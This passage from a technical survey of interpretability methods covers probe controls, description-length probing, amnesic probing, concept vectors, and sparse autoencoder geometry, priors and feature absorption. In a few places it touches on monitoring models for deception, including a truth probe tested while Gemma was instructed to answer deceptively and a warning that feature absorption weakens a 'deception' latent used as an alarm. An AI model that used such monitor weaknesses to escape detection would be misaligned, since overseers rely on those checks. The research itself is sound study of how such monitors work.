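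The objection succeeds because a control task measures how well a particular probe can memorise words from a particular layer. That is still useful for comparing two probes on one layer, but it makes comparisons between layers, including Hewitt and Liang's, hard to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* nevertheless takes high selectivity to indicate that a representation "genuinely encodes" the property. Pimentel and colleagues proposed control functions as an alternative, which compare a layer with a version of it stripped of context. The two methods may not differ much in practice. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2020) showed that their errors are the same apart from irrelevant terms, and that they mostly select the same probes.

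Sometimes the control makes little difference. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) compares when a property becomes decodable during training with when a second measure, concept energy, detects it. It covers 12 properties in each of two Pythia language models. Replacing selectivity with the raw probe score changed which came first in only 2 of the 24 cases, because the control scores hardly moved during training.

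In other cases the control adds uncertainty. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) used probes to look for benchmark questions that had leaked into a model's training data, and subtracted a control to remove differences due only to the wording. One test gave p = 0.0075, normally a clear detection. But the control was an estimate, and its standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the null distribution in the test. With this variation included, p rose to 0.0745, and Braun reports no contamination.

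### Counting the effort

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how hard it is to reach a given accuracy. In its setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends the first batch uncompressed, using log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of possible labels. Both then train the same probe on that batch. Alice uses the probe to compress the next batch, using −log₂ p bits for a label to which it gives probability p. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels.

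Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no labels and the probe needs 10 examples before it gives the right answer a probability of 0.9. The first 10 labels take 1 bit each and the other 90 take 0.152 bits each, for a total of about 24 bits. If the probe needs 50 examples to reach that probability, the total is about 58 bits, although the final accuracy is the same. Voita and Titov call this the online code. Their other version, the variational code, also counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, so a complicated probe has a higher total.

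They applied both to ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The table gives the variational code lengths in thousands of bits. Layer 0 holds word vectors without context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

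At layer 0 the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags need a much longer code. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe designs. Eight of them were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten needed a shorter code for the real tags.

The measures in the table also give different answers about which layer best represents parts of speech. Layer 1 has the higher accuracy and the shorter code for real tags, but layer 2 has the higher selectivity (7.9 points against 5.6). Code length seems the better guide here, because its figure for real tags doesn't depend on how easily the probe can memorise random ones. But it still involves assumptions. *Pareto Probing* objects that the result depends on a prior over the probe's weights, which an analyst could choose to favour certain probes. The agreement across ten probe designs makes this less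 worrying, but all ten were ordinary networks with one or two hidden layers.

### Decodable and used

None of these measures can show whether the model uses the property. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy in which a property had the same value in every training example, so it could not help the model with its task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the model's activations.

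In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) test whether a network uses a property by removing that property from its activations and observing how its output changes. They remove it with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), in which they train a linear probe for the property, delete the directions the probe relies on, train another probe on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe does better than guessing the most common label. As a control, they delete the same number of random directions.

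*Amnesic Probing* removed information from BERT's last layer, which the model uses to predict words, and measured the change in its accuracy. In the main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, but removing this information raised word prediction accuracy slightly, from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing coarse parts of speech lowered it from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the loss in prediction accuracy, though six is too few to establish much. When BERT had to predict hidden words instead, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about a point, slightly more than removing random directions did. The claim that BERT ignores phrase boundaries is therefore safe only when BERT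 can see the word it predicts.

INLP can remove far more than the property. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats the experiment with two gentler methods. For each class, mean projection removes the direction from the average of the other classes to the average of that class. LEACE provably removes everything a linear probe could use, while changing the activations much less than INLP does. The table shows BERT's word-prediction accuracy after fine-grained part-of-speech information is removed. Before removal, it was 94.1%.

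| Removal method | Directions removed | Accuracy after removal | Accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, original run | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| INLP, repeat run | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |

In the repeat run, removing random directions did more damage than removing part-of-speech information, so INLP gave no evidence that BERT uses parts of speech. This is unsurprising, because removing 765 random directions from 768-dimensional activations leaves almost nothing. The gentler methods do give evidence that BERT uses parts of speech, but the effect is much smaller than the original run suggested.

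Many studies test whether a network uses a value by deleting only the single direction that a probe found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why this fails. Suppose that a layer stores a value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting the first coordinate leaves (0, y). The old probe stops working, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate. If the network also reads the second copy, its output doesn't change, and the analyst wrongly concludes that the network doesn't use y.

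Jiang trained new probes after such deletions in small sequence models that tracked, for example, how deeply brackets were nested. The new probes matched the original accuracy in every case checked. Deleting more directions also changed the conclusion about whether a model uses the information. In a pretrained Mamba model, an alternative to the transformer, deleting one direction lowered accuracy on a counting task by only 0.02%, but deleting every direction INLP found eliminated almost all of that accuracy. Random deletions of the same size did little harm in the pretrained models, so these results don't have the problem that the BERT experiment had.

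All of these removal methods are linear. In the four-point example, a standard linear probe has zero weights, and the average activation is (0, 0) whether or not the signs agree. INLP, mean projection and LEACE would therefore remove nothing, and the unchanged output would not show whether the network uses agreement.

A property can also affect the output where probes can barely detect it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, a 2025 study of vision transformers that count objects, examined activations from the parts of the image that contained objects. In the middle layers, replacing these activations changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the count from them. The study found the reverse in the final layer, where probes could recover the count but replacing the activations did not change the answer.

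Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe that distinguishes true from false statements. They applied it to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was instructed to answer deceptively, and used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into latents. They ranked the latents by how closely they align with the probe, and then by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responds to them. Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing latents that ranked high on both changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing latents that ranked high only for alignment with the probe changed 6%, and removing random latents changed 1%.

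Part of this gap comes from the selection, since the shared latents had to rank high for their influence on the answer. When the team chose the latents on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the gap shrank to 12.2% against 8.5%. The probe's own top-ranked latents still had more effect than random latents, so its direction gave some information about what the model used, though it was a poor guide.

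### Concepts chosen in advance

A probe can test only for properties that someone has thought to label. If a network's output is h1 × h2, for example, the output in the four-point layer's case depends on whether the signs of h1 and h2 agree, and neither sign alone helps predict it. An analyst who probes that layer only for the two individual signs gets two perfect scores and may think there is nothing left to find, without having tested for agreement.

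Concept activation vectors have the same limit. Been Kim and colleagues introduced them in 2018 to explain image classifiers in terms that people understand. The analyst collects pictures of a concept, such as stripes, and a set of unrelated pictures, then trains a linear classifier to separate the activations that the two sets produce. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary and points towards the concept. The method then computes the dot product of v and the gradient of a class output, such as "zebra", with respect to the activations. A positive result means that moving the activations slightly towards stripes would raise the zebra output. The final score is the share of zebra pictures for which the result is positive.

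The analyst chooses the concepts and the example pictures, and the method assumes that each concept is a single direction, v. If most of the striped pictures show animals, the v for stripes may partly represent animals. A well-chosen concept can also look irrelevant if it isn't a direction. Suppose the output is h1 × h2 and the concept is "signs agree", tested at the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The gradient is (1, 1) at the first point and (−1, −1) at the second, so the slope along almost any v is positive at one and negative at the other. The score is 50%, which looks like no consistent effect, although the output depends only on whether the signs agree.

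## Sparse autoencoders and the assumption that features are directions

Sparse autoencoders don't require researchers to choose concepts in advance, but their formula still limits the shapes of concept that a single latent can pick out.

### The equations and the hypothesis behind them

A sparse autoencoder turns an activation h into a list of latent values z, then rebuilds h from that list:

z = g(Wh + b)

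ĥ = Dz + c

The first line is the encoder and the second is the decoder. Training sets the numbers in W, b, D and c. Each column of D is the vector that belongs to one latent, and there are usually several times as many latents as units in the layer. Training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λR(z)

where the first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activation and R(z) is a penalty on active latents.

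Designs differ mainly in g, the function that sets most of the scores in Wh + b to zero. ReLU sets negative scores to zero. JumpReLU keeps a score only if it exceeds a learned threshold. TopK keeps the k highest scores (fewer if some of those are negative) and needs no penalty. Given the scores (3, −1, 2), ReLU returns (3, 0, 2), while JumpReLU with a threshold of 2.5 and TopK with k = 1 both return (3, 0, 0).

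Apart from the constant c, the decoder can only produce a sum of dictionary vectors, each multiplied by a positive number. The linear representation hypothesis holds that real activations have this form. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, write it as

h = Σ a_j c_j, with every a_j > 0 and only a few terms in the sum

where the concept vectors c_j are nearly perpendicular to each other. The activation for "Paris" might be a sum of vectors for France, capital cities and art, with nothing from baseball. The vectors can't all be exactly perpendicular if the network represents more concepts than the layer has units, which most researchers believe it does. There is plenty of room for nearly perpendicular ones. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons,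 even if a linear readout has to recover each feature.

### Evidence for directions

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some features this way. Much evidence supports the weak version. When researchers raised the value of one latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model brought up the Golden Gate Bridge more in its answers. Linear probes can recover the latitude and longitude of places from LLaMA 2's activations. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a direction that separates true from false statements across many topics.

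Whether a feature looks linear can depend on how the analyst defines it. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a model trained on games of Othello, a board game with black and white discs. Linear probes trained to tell black discs from white ones were right only 62% to 75% of the time, while those trained to tell the current player's discs from the opponent's were right 99% of the time. A disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is, so it resembles the agreement of signs in the four-point example, which no linear probe could read. An analyst who had probed only for colour would have concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

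The evidence that features are directions also varies with the data. Adding and subtracting word vectors from GloVe, an early set, solved 75% of the analogies in one collection but under 30% in a larger one. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, researchers found linear representations of relations that often appear in text, such as country and capital, but not of rarer ones, such as company and chief executive.

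*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) also offers a theoretical argument, proving that concepts come to be represented linearly in a simplified model of next-token prediction. Lee and colleagues point out that this proof covers only the last layer, so it can't justify using linear methods on middle layers. They also found that many papers use the linear representation hypothesis mainly as an assumption to justify linear tools, including sparse autoencoders.

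### Circles and other exceptions

The strong version has counterexamples. The best known comes from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift can split it into two parts that are independent or that never occur together. A circle is irreducible because knowing a point's horizontal position narrows its vertical position to at most two values.

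"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" looked for features in GPT-2 that need more than one dimension, by grouping autoencoder latents whose vectors pointed in similar directions and rebuilding activations from one group at a time. Three groups showed the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in order around a circle. The paper then tested whether models use the circles to complete prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Moving the activation to another day's place on the circle, and setting the rest of it to its average, changed the answer in early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation.

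The circle lies in a flat plane, so it contradicts only the claim that every feature is a single direction. It is also unclear how common such features are. The three circles ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 groups on Engels and colleagues' measure of irreducibility, and the team doesn't know why it found so few other interpretable ones.

Researchers also cannot tell from a circular arrangement how the model calculates with it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B works out which month is six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than moving six steps around the circle of months.

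Mackey and colleagues tried to separate the linear part of an activation from the curved part by projecting the activation onto the directions in which its neighbours lie. This keeps an activation on a straight ray from the origin, because its neighbours lie along the same ray, but removes one on a circle around the origin, because its neighbours lie at right angles to it. In three language models, the projection kept most of the interpretable content, except on tasks with known curved structure. However, the researchers measured interpretable content with the J-lens, which translates activations into words through a linear map, so the comparison may favour the linear part.

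### From the encoder's formula to the shape of a concept

Hindupur and colleagues derive each design's assumption from its encoder. They first show that the encoder's nonlinearity, g, is a projection, meaning it replaces the scores with the nearest list in a permitted set. For ReLU, that set contains every list without negative numbers. For TopK, the lists must also have at most k numbers above zero. JumpReLU combines two such projections.

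The permitted set determines where in activation space a latent can be active. A ReLU latent with weights w and bias b is active when w·h + b > 0, so its region is one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU's threshold moves the boundary but leaves it flat. A TopK latent is active when its score is among the k highest. Without biases, doubling h doubles every score and keeps their order, so whether the latent is active depends only on h's direction from the origin. In two dimensions, its region consists of wedges that meet at the origin.

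For a latent to respond to only one concept, the region where it activates must contain that concept's activations and exclude all others. ReLU and JumpReLU therefore assume that a flat boundary can separate each concept from the rest. TopK assumes that concepts lie at different angles. It also uses the same number of latents for every activation, which suits concepts that all vary along the same number of dimensions.

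Suppose a layer has a single unit, and the activations for three concepts cluster around 1, 2 and 3. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent can isolate the cluster at 1 by being active only below 1.5, or the cluster at 3 by being active only above 2.5. But a threshold that includes the cluster at 2 always includes one of its neighbours. Researchers score such matches with F1, which combines precision (the share of the latent's active cases that belong to the concept) and recall (the share of the concept's cases in which the latent is active). If the clusters are equally large, the best latent for the middle one has a precision of ½ and a recall of 1:

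F1 = 2 × (½ × 1) / (½ + 1) = 2/3

TopK does no better, because all three clusters lie in the same direction from zero. Practical versions subtract a learned centre first, but a line has only two directions from any point, too few for each of the three clusters to have its own. A single latent with the values 1, 2 and 3 would reconstruct all three clusters perfectly, so low reconstruction error does not mean that the latents match the concepts.

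Hindupur and colleagues designed an alternative, SpaDE, that measures distances instead. Each latent has a prototype p_i, a point in activation space, and the encoder computes

z = sparsemax(−λd), where d_i = ‖h − p_i‖²

Sparsemax subtracts the same number from every score and sets negative results to zero. The number is whatever makes the resulting latent values add up to 1. Here λ controls how quickly a latent switches off with distance from its prototype. With prototypes at 1, 2 and 3 and λ = 2, the middle latent is active only between 1.25 and 2.75, so it isolates the middle cluster if the clusters are narrow enough.

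| Design | Region where a latent is active | Concepts it suits |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | One side of a flat boundary | Those that a flat boundary can cut off from the rest |
| TopK | Wedges that meet at one point | Those at different angles, with equal numbers of dimensions |
| SpaDE | An area near a prototype | Those some distance apart |

### Tests on clusters, grammar and photographs

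In their first experiment, Hindupur and colleagues placed six clusters in a plane, 60 degrees apart, alternately at distances 1 and 3 from the origin. A straight line can separate any one of the far clusters from the other five. Each near cluster lies inside the triangle formed by the far ones, so any half-plane that contains it also contains a far cluster.

ReLU and JumpReLU reached an F1 of 1 on a far cluster but at most 0.5 on a near one. The geometry allows about 2/3 on the near cluster, so their assumption explains only part of the shortfall. SpaDE reached 1 on both, though it sometimes split a cluster in two. TopK scored only moderately on both, even though all six clusters lie at different angles. It had learned to use two latents as coordinates for the whole plane, which reconstructed the data very accurately but did not isolate the clusters.

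The second experiment used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with the same total variance spread over 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only once k exceeded the cluster's dimension. The team tried only powers of two, so the smallest cluster reached 80% at k = 8. Eight fixed directions could cover that cluster but would capture only 6% of the largest cluster's variance. TopK can choose different latents for each activation, which helps, but no small k worked for every cluster. The other three designs used more latents for the larger clusters, and at one setting SpaDE's number of active latents nearly matched each cluster's dimension.

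Similar differences appeared in trained networks. Hindupur and colleagues trained small transformers on sentences from an artificial, English-like grammar and used the parts of speech as concepts. SpaDE's best latents matched the parts of speech with an F1 of 1. ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower and did best at a different level of sparsity for each part of speech, and TopK needed a different k for each. The comparison favored these three designs, because the team reported each one's best results from a range of settings but reused SpaDE's setting from the artificial clusters.

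With DINOv2, a vision model, the concepts were ten classes of photograph. SpaDE's best latents again matched the classes most closely, with a perfect F1 score for four of them: tench (a fish), English springer, French horn and gas pump. Some pairs of SpaDE latents were still active together across classes.

SpaDE assumes that concepts are separated by ordinary distance, as Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a network represents praise as a single direction, with mild approval at 1 and enthusiastic praise at 10. One ReLU latent can represent the whole range. If λ is high enough to separate nearby clusters, SpaDE needs several prototypes along the line, and an analyst would see several kinds of praise instead of one concept that varies in strength.

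The tests also involved only concepts that exclude each other. A word is either a noun or a verb in a given sentence, and each photograph belonged to one class. The linear representation hypothesis is mainly about activations that combine several concepts, like the one for "Paris". The experiments are therefore good evidence that the encoder affects which concepts a latent can isolate, but much weaker evidence that SpaDE is a better general choice.

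### Curves cut into local pieces

Place the seven days evenly around a circle of radius 1, about 51 degrees apart. Give each day a latent whose vector points at it and whose value is

max(0, 5 cos θ − 4)

where θ is the angle between the activation and that vector. The value is 1 on the latent's own day and 0 on every other day, so seven such latents rebuild all seven points exactly, with one active at a time. Four latents that point right, left, up and down can also rebuild every point, but usually with two active. A penalty on active latents favours the solution with seven. The analyst then finds a Monday latent, a Tuesday latent and so on, and no single latent shows that the days form a circle.

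Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that real autoencoders cut up curved structures in much this way. In this literature, a manifold is a low-dimensional curved surface or line on which a concept's activations lie. They call it capture when a small, fixed group of latents rebuilds the whole structure, and shattering when separate latents cover separate pieces. Dilution is the intermediate case, in which many overlapping latents cover the structure redundantly.

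Researchers trained five autoencoder designs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and found mostly dilution, meaning that reconstructing a structure took far more latents than it had dimensions. For calendar years, most of the autoencoders learned some latents that were active for years with a particular last digit and others that carried information about the decade. For days of the week, the shapes of the regions where latents were active reflected each design's assumptions, with flat boundaries for ReLU and divisions by angle for TopK.

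Counting latents can therefore distort the picture of what a network represents. Mackey and colleagues trained a small network both to add numbers modulo 53, which it did using two circles, and to reproduce a list of eight numbers, which it stored linearly. Of the 28 latents in their autoencoder, 22 covered pieces of the surface that the two circles form together, and the other 6 were for the list.

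### Reading latents in groups

If individual latents show only pieces, an analyst can try to interpret several together. This works for the clusters at 1, 2 and 3. If one latent is active above 1.5 and another below 2.5, only the cluster at 2 activates both.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows when a group of ReLU latents can isolate a concept. If every latent in the group must be active, the group can isolate a concept only when no other activations lie within the concept's convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains it. A concept that covers the clusters at 1 and 3 but not the one at 2 fails this condition. Requiring only one of two latents to be active would isolate it, but then the analyst has to choose a rule for combining latents as well as the latents themselves.

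In an artificial test with a concept surrounded by others, using seven ReLU latents instead of one raised F1 from 0.405 to 0.887. The gains on real data were uneven. Five latents raised F1 for photographs of tench from 0.446 to 0.768, but three raised it for one-star reviews only from 0.541 to 0.590. For 12 of the 15 real concepts, a single TopK latent gave the best result of all the autoencoders and groups that Zhang and colleagues tried. They selected latents by how well each matched the labels, so grouping them this way requires concepts chosen in advance, as a probe does.

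Forming groups without labels requires a way to tell which latents belong together. Engels and colleagues used similar directions, but latents for the same structure need not point the same way. The Monday and Thursday latents in the example point in almost opposite directions. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, argue more generally that similarity of direction is not enough to describe how latents interact. Their measure for latents i and j is

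I_ij = (d_i · d_j) × average of z_i z_j

where d_i and d_j are the latents' vectors. Monday's and Tuesday's vectors overlap considerably, with a dot product of 0.62, but the two latents are never active together, so I_ij is zero.

Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of grouping latents and found that grouping them by similar direction did not recover the known structures. The clearest groups came from grouping latents by how often they were active together, and from an Ising model, which estimates how strongly each pair of latents tends to activate together or exclude each other after accounting for the other latents. This comparison used only three structures with three latents each. On a full autoencoder, the Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as a previously unlabelled structure for the degree of measurement error in scientific text.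 Bhalla and colleagues still call grouping a workaround, because latents that respond to several things blur the boundaries between groups.

Grouping latents can recover a structure that the autoencoder has split, and the analyst no longer has to assume one latent per concept. But the analyst now has to assume something about which latents belong together, and a group may not mean anything. When Zhang and colleagues combined pairs of latents in autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, some pairs gave sensible new concepts, such as words for adding, inserting and deleting. Others had no apparent meaning, even though the latents were often active together.

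Drawing a smooth curve through a group's activations also assumes that the points between them mean something. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this for the days of the week in Llama-3.1-8B. When they moved layer 2 activations around the circle of days at a constant speed, the model's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. The same movement in layer 28, close to the output, produced a smoother change.

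If the positions between two days on the circle represented the time of day, moving an activation halfway to the next day should change the hour the model predicts. This move changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move along a direction off the circle, which separates early from late, changed it by one to two hours. In ordinary web text, the activations also formed seven clusters once Gupta and colleagues removed the shift that the surrounding words gave to all seven days alike. They conclude that the circle is better understood as seven separate states, though they have not tested continuous concepts such as colour.

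## Assumptions about how many features are active, and when

Training penalises active latents, which is one reason an autoencoder may represent the circle of days of the week with seven latents that activate one at a time instead of four that activate in combination. The penalty is in effect an assumption about how many features are active at once and whether that number changes over the course of a text.

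### The penalty as a prior

For one token, the training loss is ‖h − Dz‖² + λR(z), leaving out the constant c. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, read this loss as Bayesian estimation, much as one can read the image penalties in feature visualisation. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the latent values z given the activation h is proportional to P(h | z) × P(z). The most probable z therefore minimises −log P(h | z) − log P(z), which equals the loss, up to a constant, if

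P(h | z) ∝ exp(−‖h − Dz‖²)

P(z) ∝ exp(−λR(z))

The squared error corresponds to the likelihood, which assumes that activations scatter around Dz with Gaussian noise. The sparsity penalty corresponds to the prior.

The L1 penalty, common in early sparse autoencoders, adds up the sizes of the latent values. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the prior becomes

P(z) ∝ exp(−λ|z₁|) × exp(−λ|z₂|) × ...

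Each factor is a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. ReLU latents are never negative, so only the right-hand side applies to them. The prior treats the latents as independent and pulls each one towards zero. Suppose one latent, with a vector of length 1, must reconstruct an activation of length 3 in the same direction. A latent value of z = 3 would reconstruct it exactly, but with λ = 2 the loss (3 − z)² + 2z is lowest at z = 2. Researchers mostly chose L1 because it is easier to optimise than a count of active latents, not because they believed that latents follow a Laplace distribution.

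Training also adds up the loss over all the tokens in a text, so the prior for the whole text is a product with one factor per token. It treats the latents at each token as independent draws from the same distribution, as if the latents on one word gave no information about those on the next. Lubana and colleagues derived similar priors for other designs:

| Design | How many latents are active on a token | Which latents are active |
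|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | No separate assumption | Each latent is an independent draw |
| JumpReLU with a penalty on the count | Any number, with smaller numbers more probable | All combinations of that size are equally likely |
| TopK | Exactly k | All combinations of k are equally likely |
| BatchTopK | k on average over a batch of tokens | All combinations of a given size are equally likely |

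A prior of this kind doesn't prevent the fitted latents from being correlated. If two neighbouring tokens have similar activations, the autoencoder will often give them similar latents. JumpReLU and BatchTopK can also use more latents late in a text than early on. TopK's limit is stricter because data can't override it.

### Activations along a text

Lubana and colleagues tested the assumption on two language models. At each position in the text, they estimated the intrinsic dimension of the activations, which is roughly the number of directions in which they vary around a typical point. This dimension rose steadily along the text, as one would expect if the model has more to keep track of later on. In artificial data with the same statistics at every position, it stayed nearly constant.

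They also measured how much of an activation lies in the directions that earlier activations span. With a context of 500 tokens, these directions explained up to 80% of the variance. In a model with 2,304-dimensional activations, such as Gemma-2-2B, 500 random directions would explain only about 22%, so tokens in a text are clearly not independent draws.

The rising dimension causes trouble if it exceeds the number of latents that may be active. Suppose the activations near some point fill a small flat patch, so that they vary in two directions, but only one latent may be active at a time. A single latent can reconstruct only points on one line, so the autoencoder must either use different latents for two points on either side of that line or reconstruct them with some error. Lubana and colleagues prove more generally that when the local dimension exceeds the number of active latents, the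 error can be low only if some nearby points use different sets of latents. An analyst would then see one latent switch off and another switch on even though the activation had barely changed. The shattering that Bhalla and colleagues describe can arise this way. The proof doesn't establish how often the dimension exceeds the limit in practice.

### Separating what the context predicts

Lubana and colleagues propose an alternative called Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation into two parts:

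h_t ≈ Dp_t + Dn_t

The predictable part, p_t, comes from an attention layer that forms a weighted average of information from earlier tokens. An ordinary TopK or BatchTopK encoder then computes the novel part, n_t, from what remains, and only this part has to be sparse. The method reconstructed activations about as well as standard autoencoders did, and the predictable part supplied roughly 80% of the size of the reconstruction.

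In 50 synthetic stories with clear event boundaries, the predictable part was much more similar for tokens from the same event than for tokens from different events. The novel part and the standard autoencoders showed little similarity between tokens, whether or not they came from the same event. In chat transcripts, the predictable part separated the user's words from the assistant's and changed smoothly within a conversation.

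Some of this smoothness must come from the method, because an average over earlier tokens changes slowly whatever the text is about. Comparing the predictable part with a plain running average of past activations would show how much. The same doubt applies to a test on sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" turns out to be a verb. The predictable part related the words in these sentences the same way as in unambiguous versions such as "The sailors man the boat". Lubana and colleagues take this as a sign that it captures the correct reading, but a code that mostly ignores individual words would also change little between the two versions.

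An intervention gives better evidence. The researchers generated a random walk on a small graph whose nodes were everyday words, and the language model learned from the sequence alone to predict which words could come next. They replaced the last token's position in the predictable code with that of another node. For four of the nine nodes, the model's predictions changed to match the new node's neighbours. The success was modest, but averaging alone would not explain it, and none of the other codes they tried allowed such edits.

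Temporal Feature Analysis still assumes that the novel parts are independent draws from one distribution, and Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that one could reasonably doubt this. Training can also fail. In Llama models, the novel part often dominated and made the predictable part useless until the team switched from TopK to BatchTopK. At a layer about 80% of the way through Llama, the predictable part did not dominate. Lubana and colleagues suggest that the standard assumption may suit such late layers better, because a model about to output a word may discard context it no longer needs.

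### An "animal" latent that misses dogs

The preference for few active latents can also change what a latent means. Suppose a network represents "animal" and "dog" as perpendicular vectors a and d, each of length 1. The activation is a for most animals and a + d for dogs. A natural dictionary has one latent for each vector, so a dog activates two latents.

A second dictionary keeps a but replaces d with the combined vector a + d. Representing a dog now takes only the combined latent, provided that the "animal" latent stays off. The encoder can keep it off by setting its value to ReLU(a·h − d·h), which is 1 for other animals and 1 − 1 = 0 for dogs. Both dictionaries rebuild every activation exactly. If a fifth of the animals are dogs, the second uses 1 latent per animal on average instead of 1.2, so it incurs a lower penalty. The "animal" latent is then active only on animals, but never on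 dogs.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect feature absorption and produced it with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, an autoencoder recovered all four. When one occurred only alongside another, the autoencoder learned the kind of dictionary described above for those two but still recovered the other two correctly.

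They found the same effect in Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Gemma 2 models. One latent seemed to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not activate on the token "short". A latent specific to "short" activated instead. Switching off that latent greatly reduced the model's tendency to name S as the first letter. The researchers then removed the "starts with S" direction, which they had found with a probe, from the latent's vector. After that, switching the latent off had no significant effect, so the "short" latent had been supplying the first-letter information.

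Chanin and colleagues detected absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the main latent is completely inactive. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, reports that the main latent often remains weakly active while other latents compensate.

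Feature splitting, in which one general latent in a small dictionary becomes several specific ones in a larger dictionary, is less harmful than absorption. Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L", which an analyst can recognise and combine. Absorption is harder to notice because people usually interpret a latent from the examples that activate it, and those examples look right. To find the examples where the latent wrongly stays inactive, Chanin and colleagues needed to know in advance which tokens start with S. Anyone using a "deception" latent as an alarm would have no such list, which would be a serious problem.

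### Too few or too many active latents

Researchers call the average number of active latents L0, and often treat it as a free choice between a simpler description and a more accurate one. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that a wrong L0 leads the autoencoder to learn wrong features. Suppose two features have perpendicular vectors of length 1. Both are present in 60% of activations and each occurs alone in 20%, but the autoencoder can use only one latent at a time. With the correct vectors, it misses one feature whenever both are present, so the average squared error is 0.6. Tilting each vector 30 degrees towards the other lowers the error to 0.18, but each latent then mixes the two features.

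Their first experiment had five features, each present 40% of the time, so two were active on average. One feature tended to occur with each of the other four. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. The researchers started another with the correct dictionary but an L0 of 1.8, and training mixed the feature that occurred with the others into the latents for those four. When they made that feature less likely to occur with the others, training mixed in a negative amount of it instead.

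In a larger test with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average, an L0 of 5 caused mixing in every latent. An L0 of 18 also caused mixing but left many latents correct. At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary at the same L0. A researcher who picked the dictionary with the lower error would therefore reject the correct one.

The correct features of real models are unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure how much the dictionary vectors overlap on average. Mixing the same features into many latents increases this overlap, and in the artificial data the overlap was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Probes that used a few latents also worked best at an L0 of around 200, but many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100.

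It is less clear that 200 is the correct number. For one Gemma layer, the overlap barely changed over a wide range of L0 values, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. Chanin and colleagues, also working with Gemma-2-2B, found the cleanest first-letter latents at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second, though they warn against treating these as optimal. Different latents may need different limits, since at an L0 of 750 Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that some latents had become purer while others mixed more features.

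### The size of the dictionary

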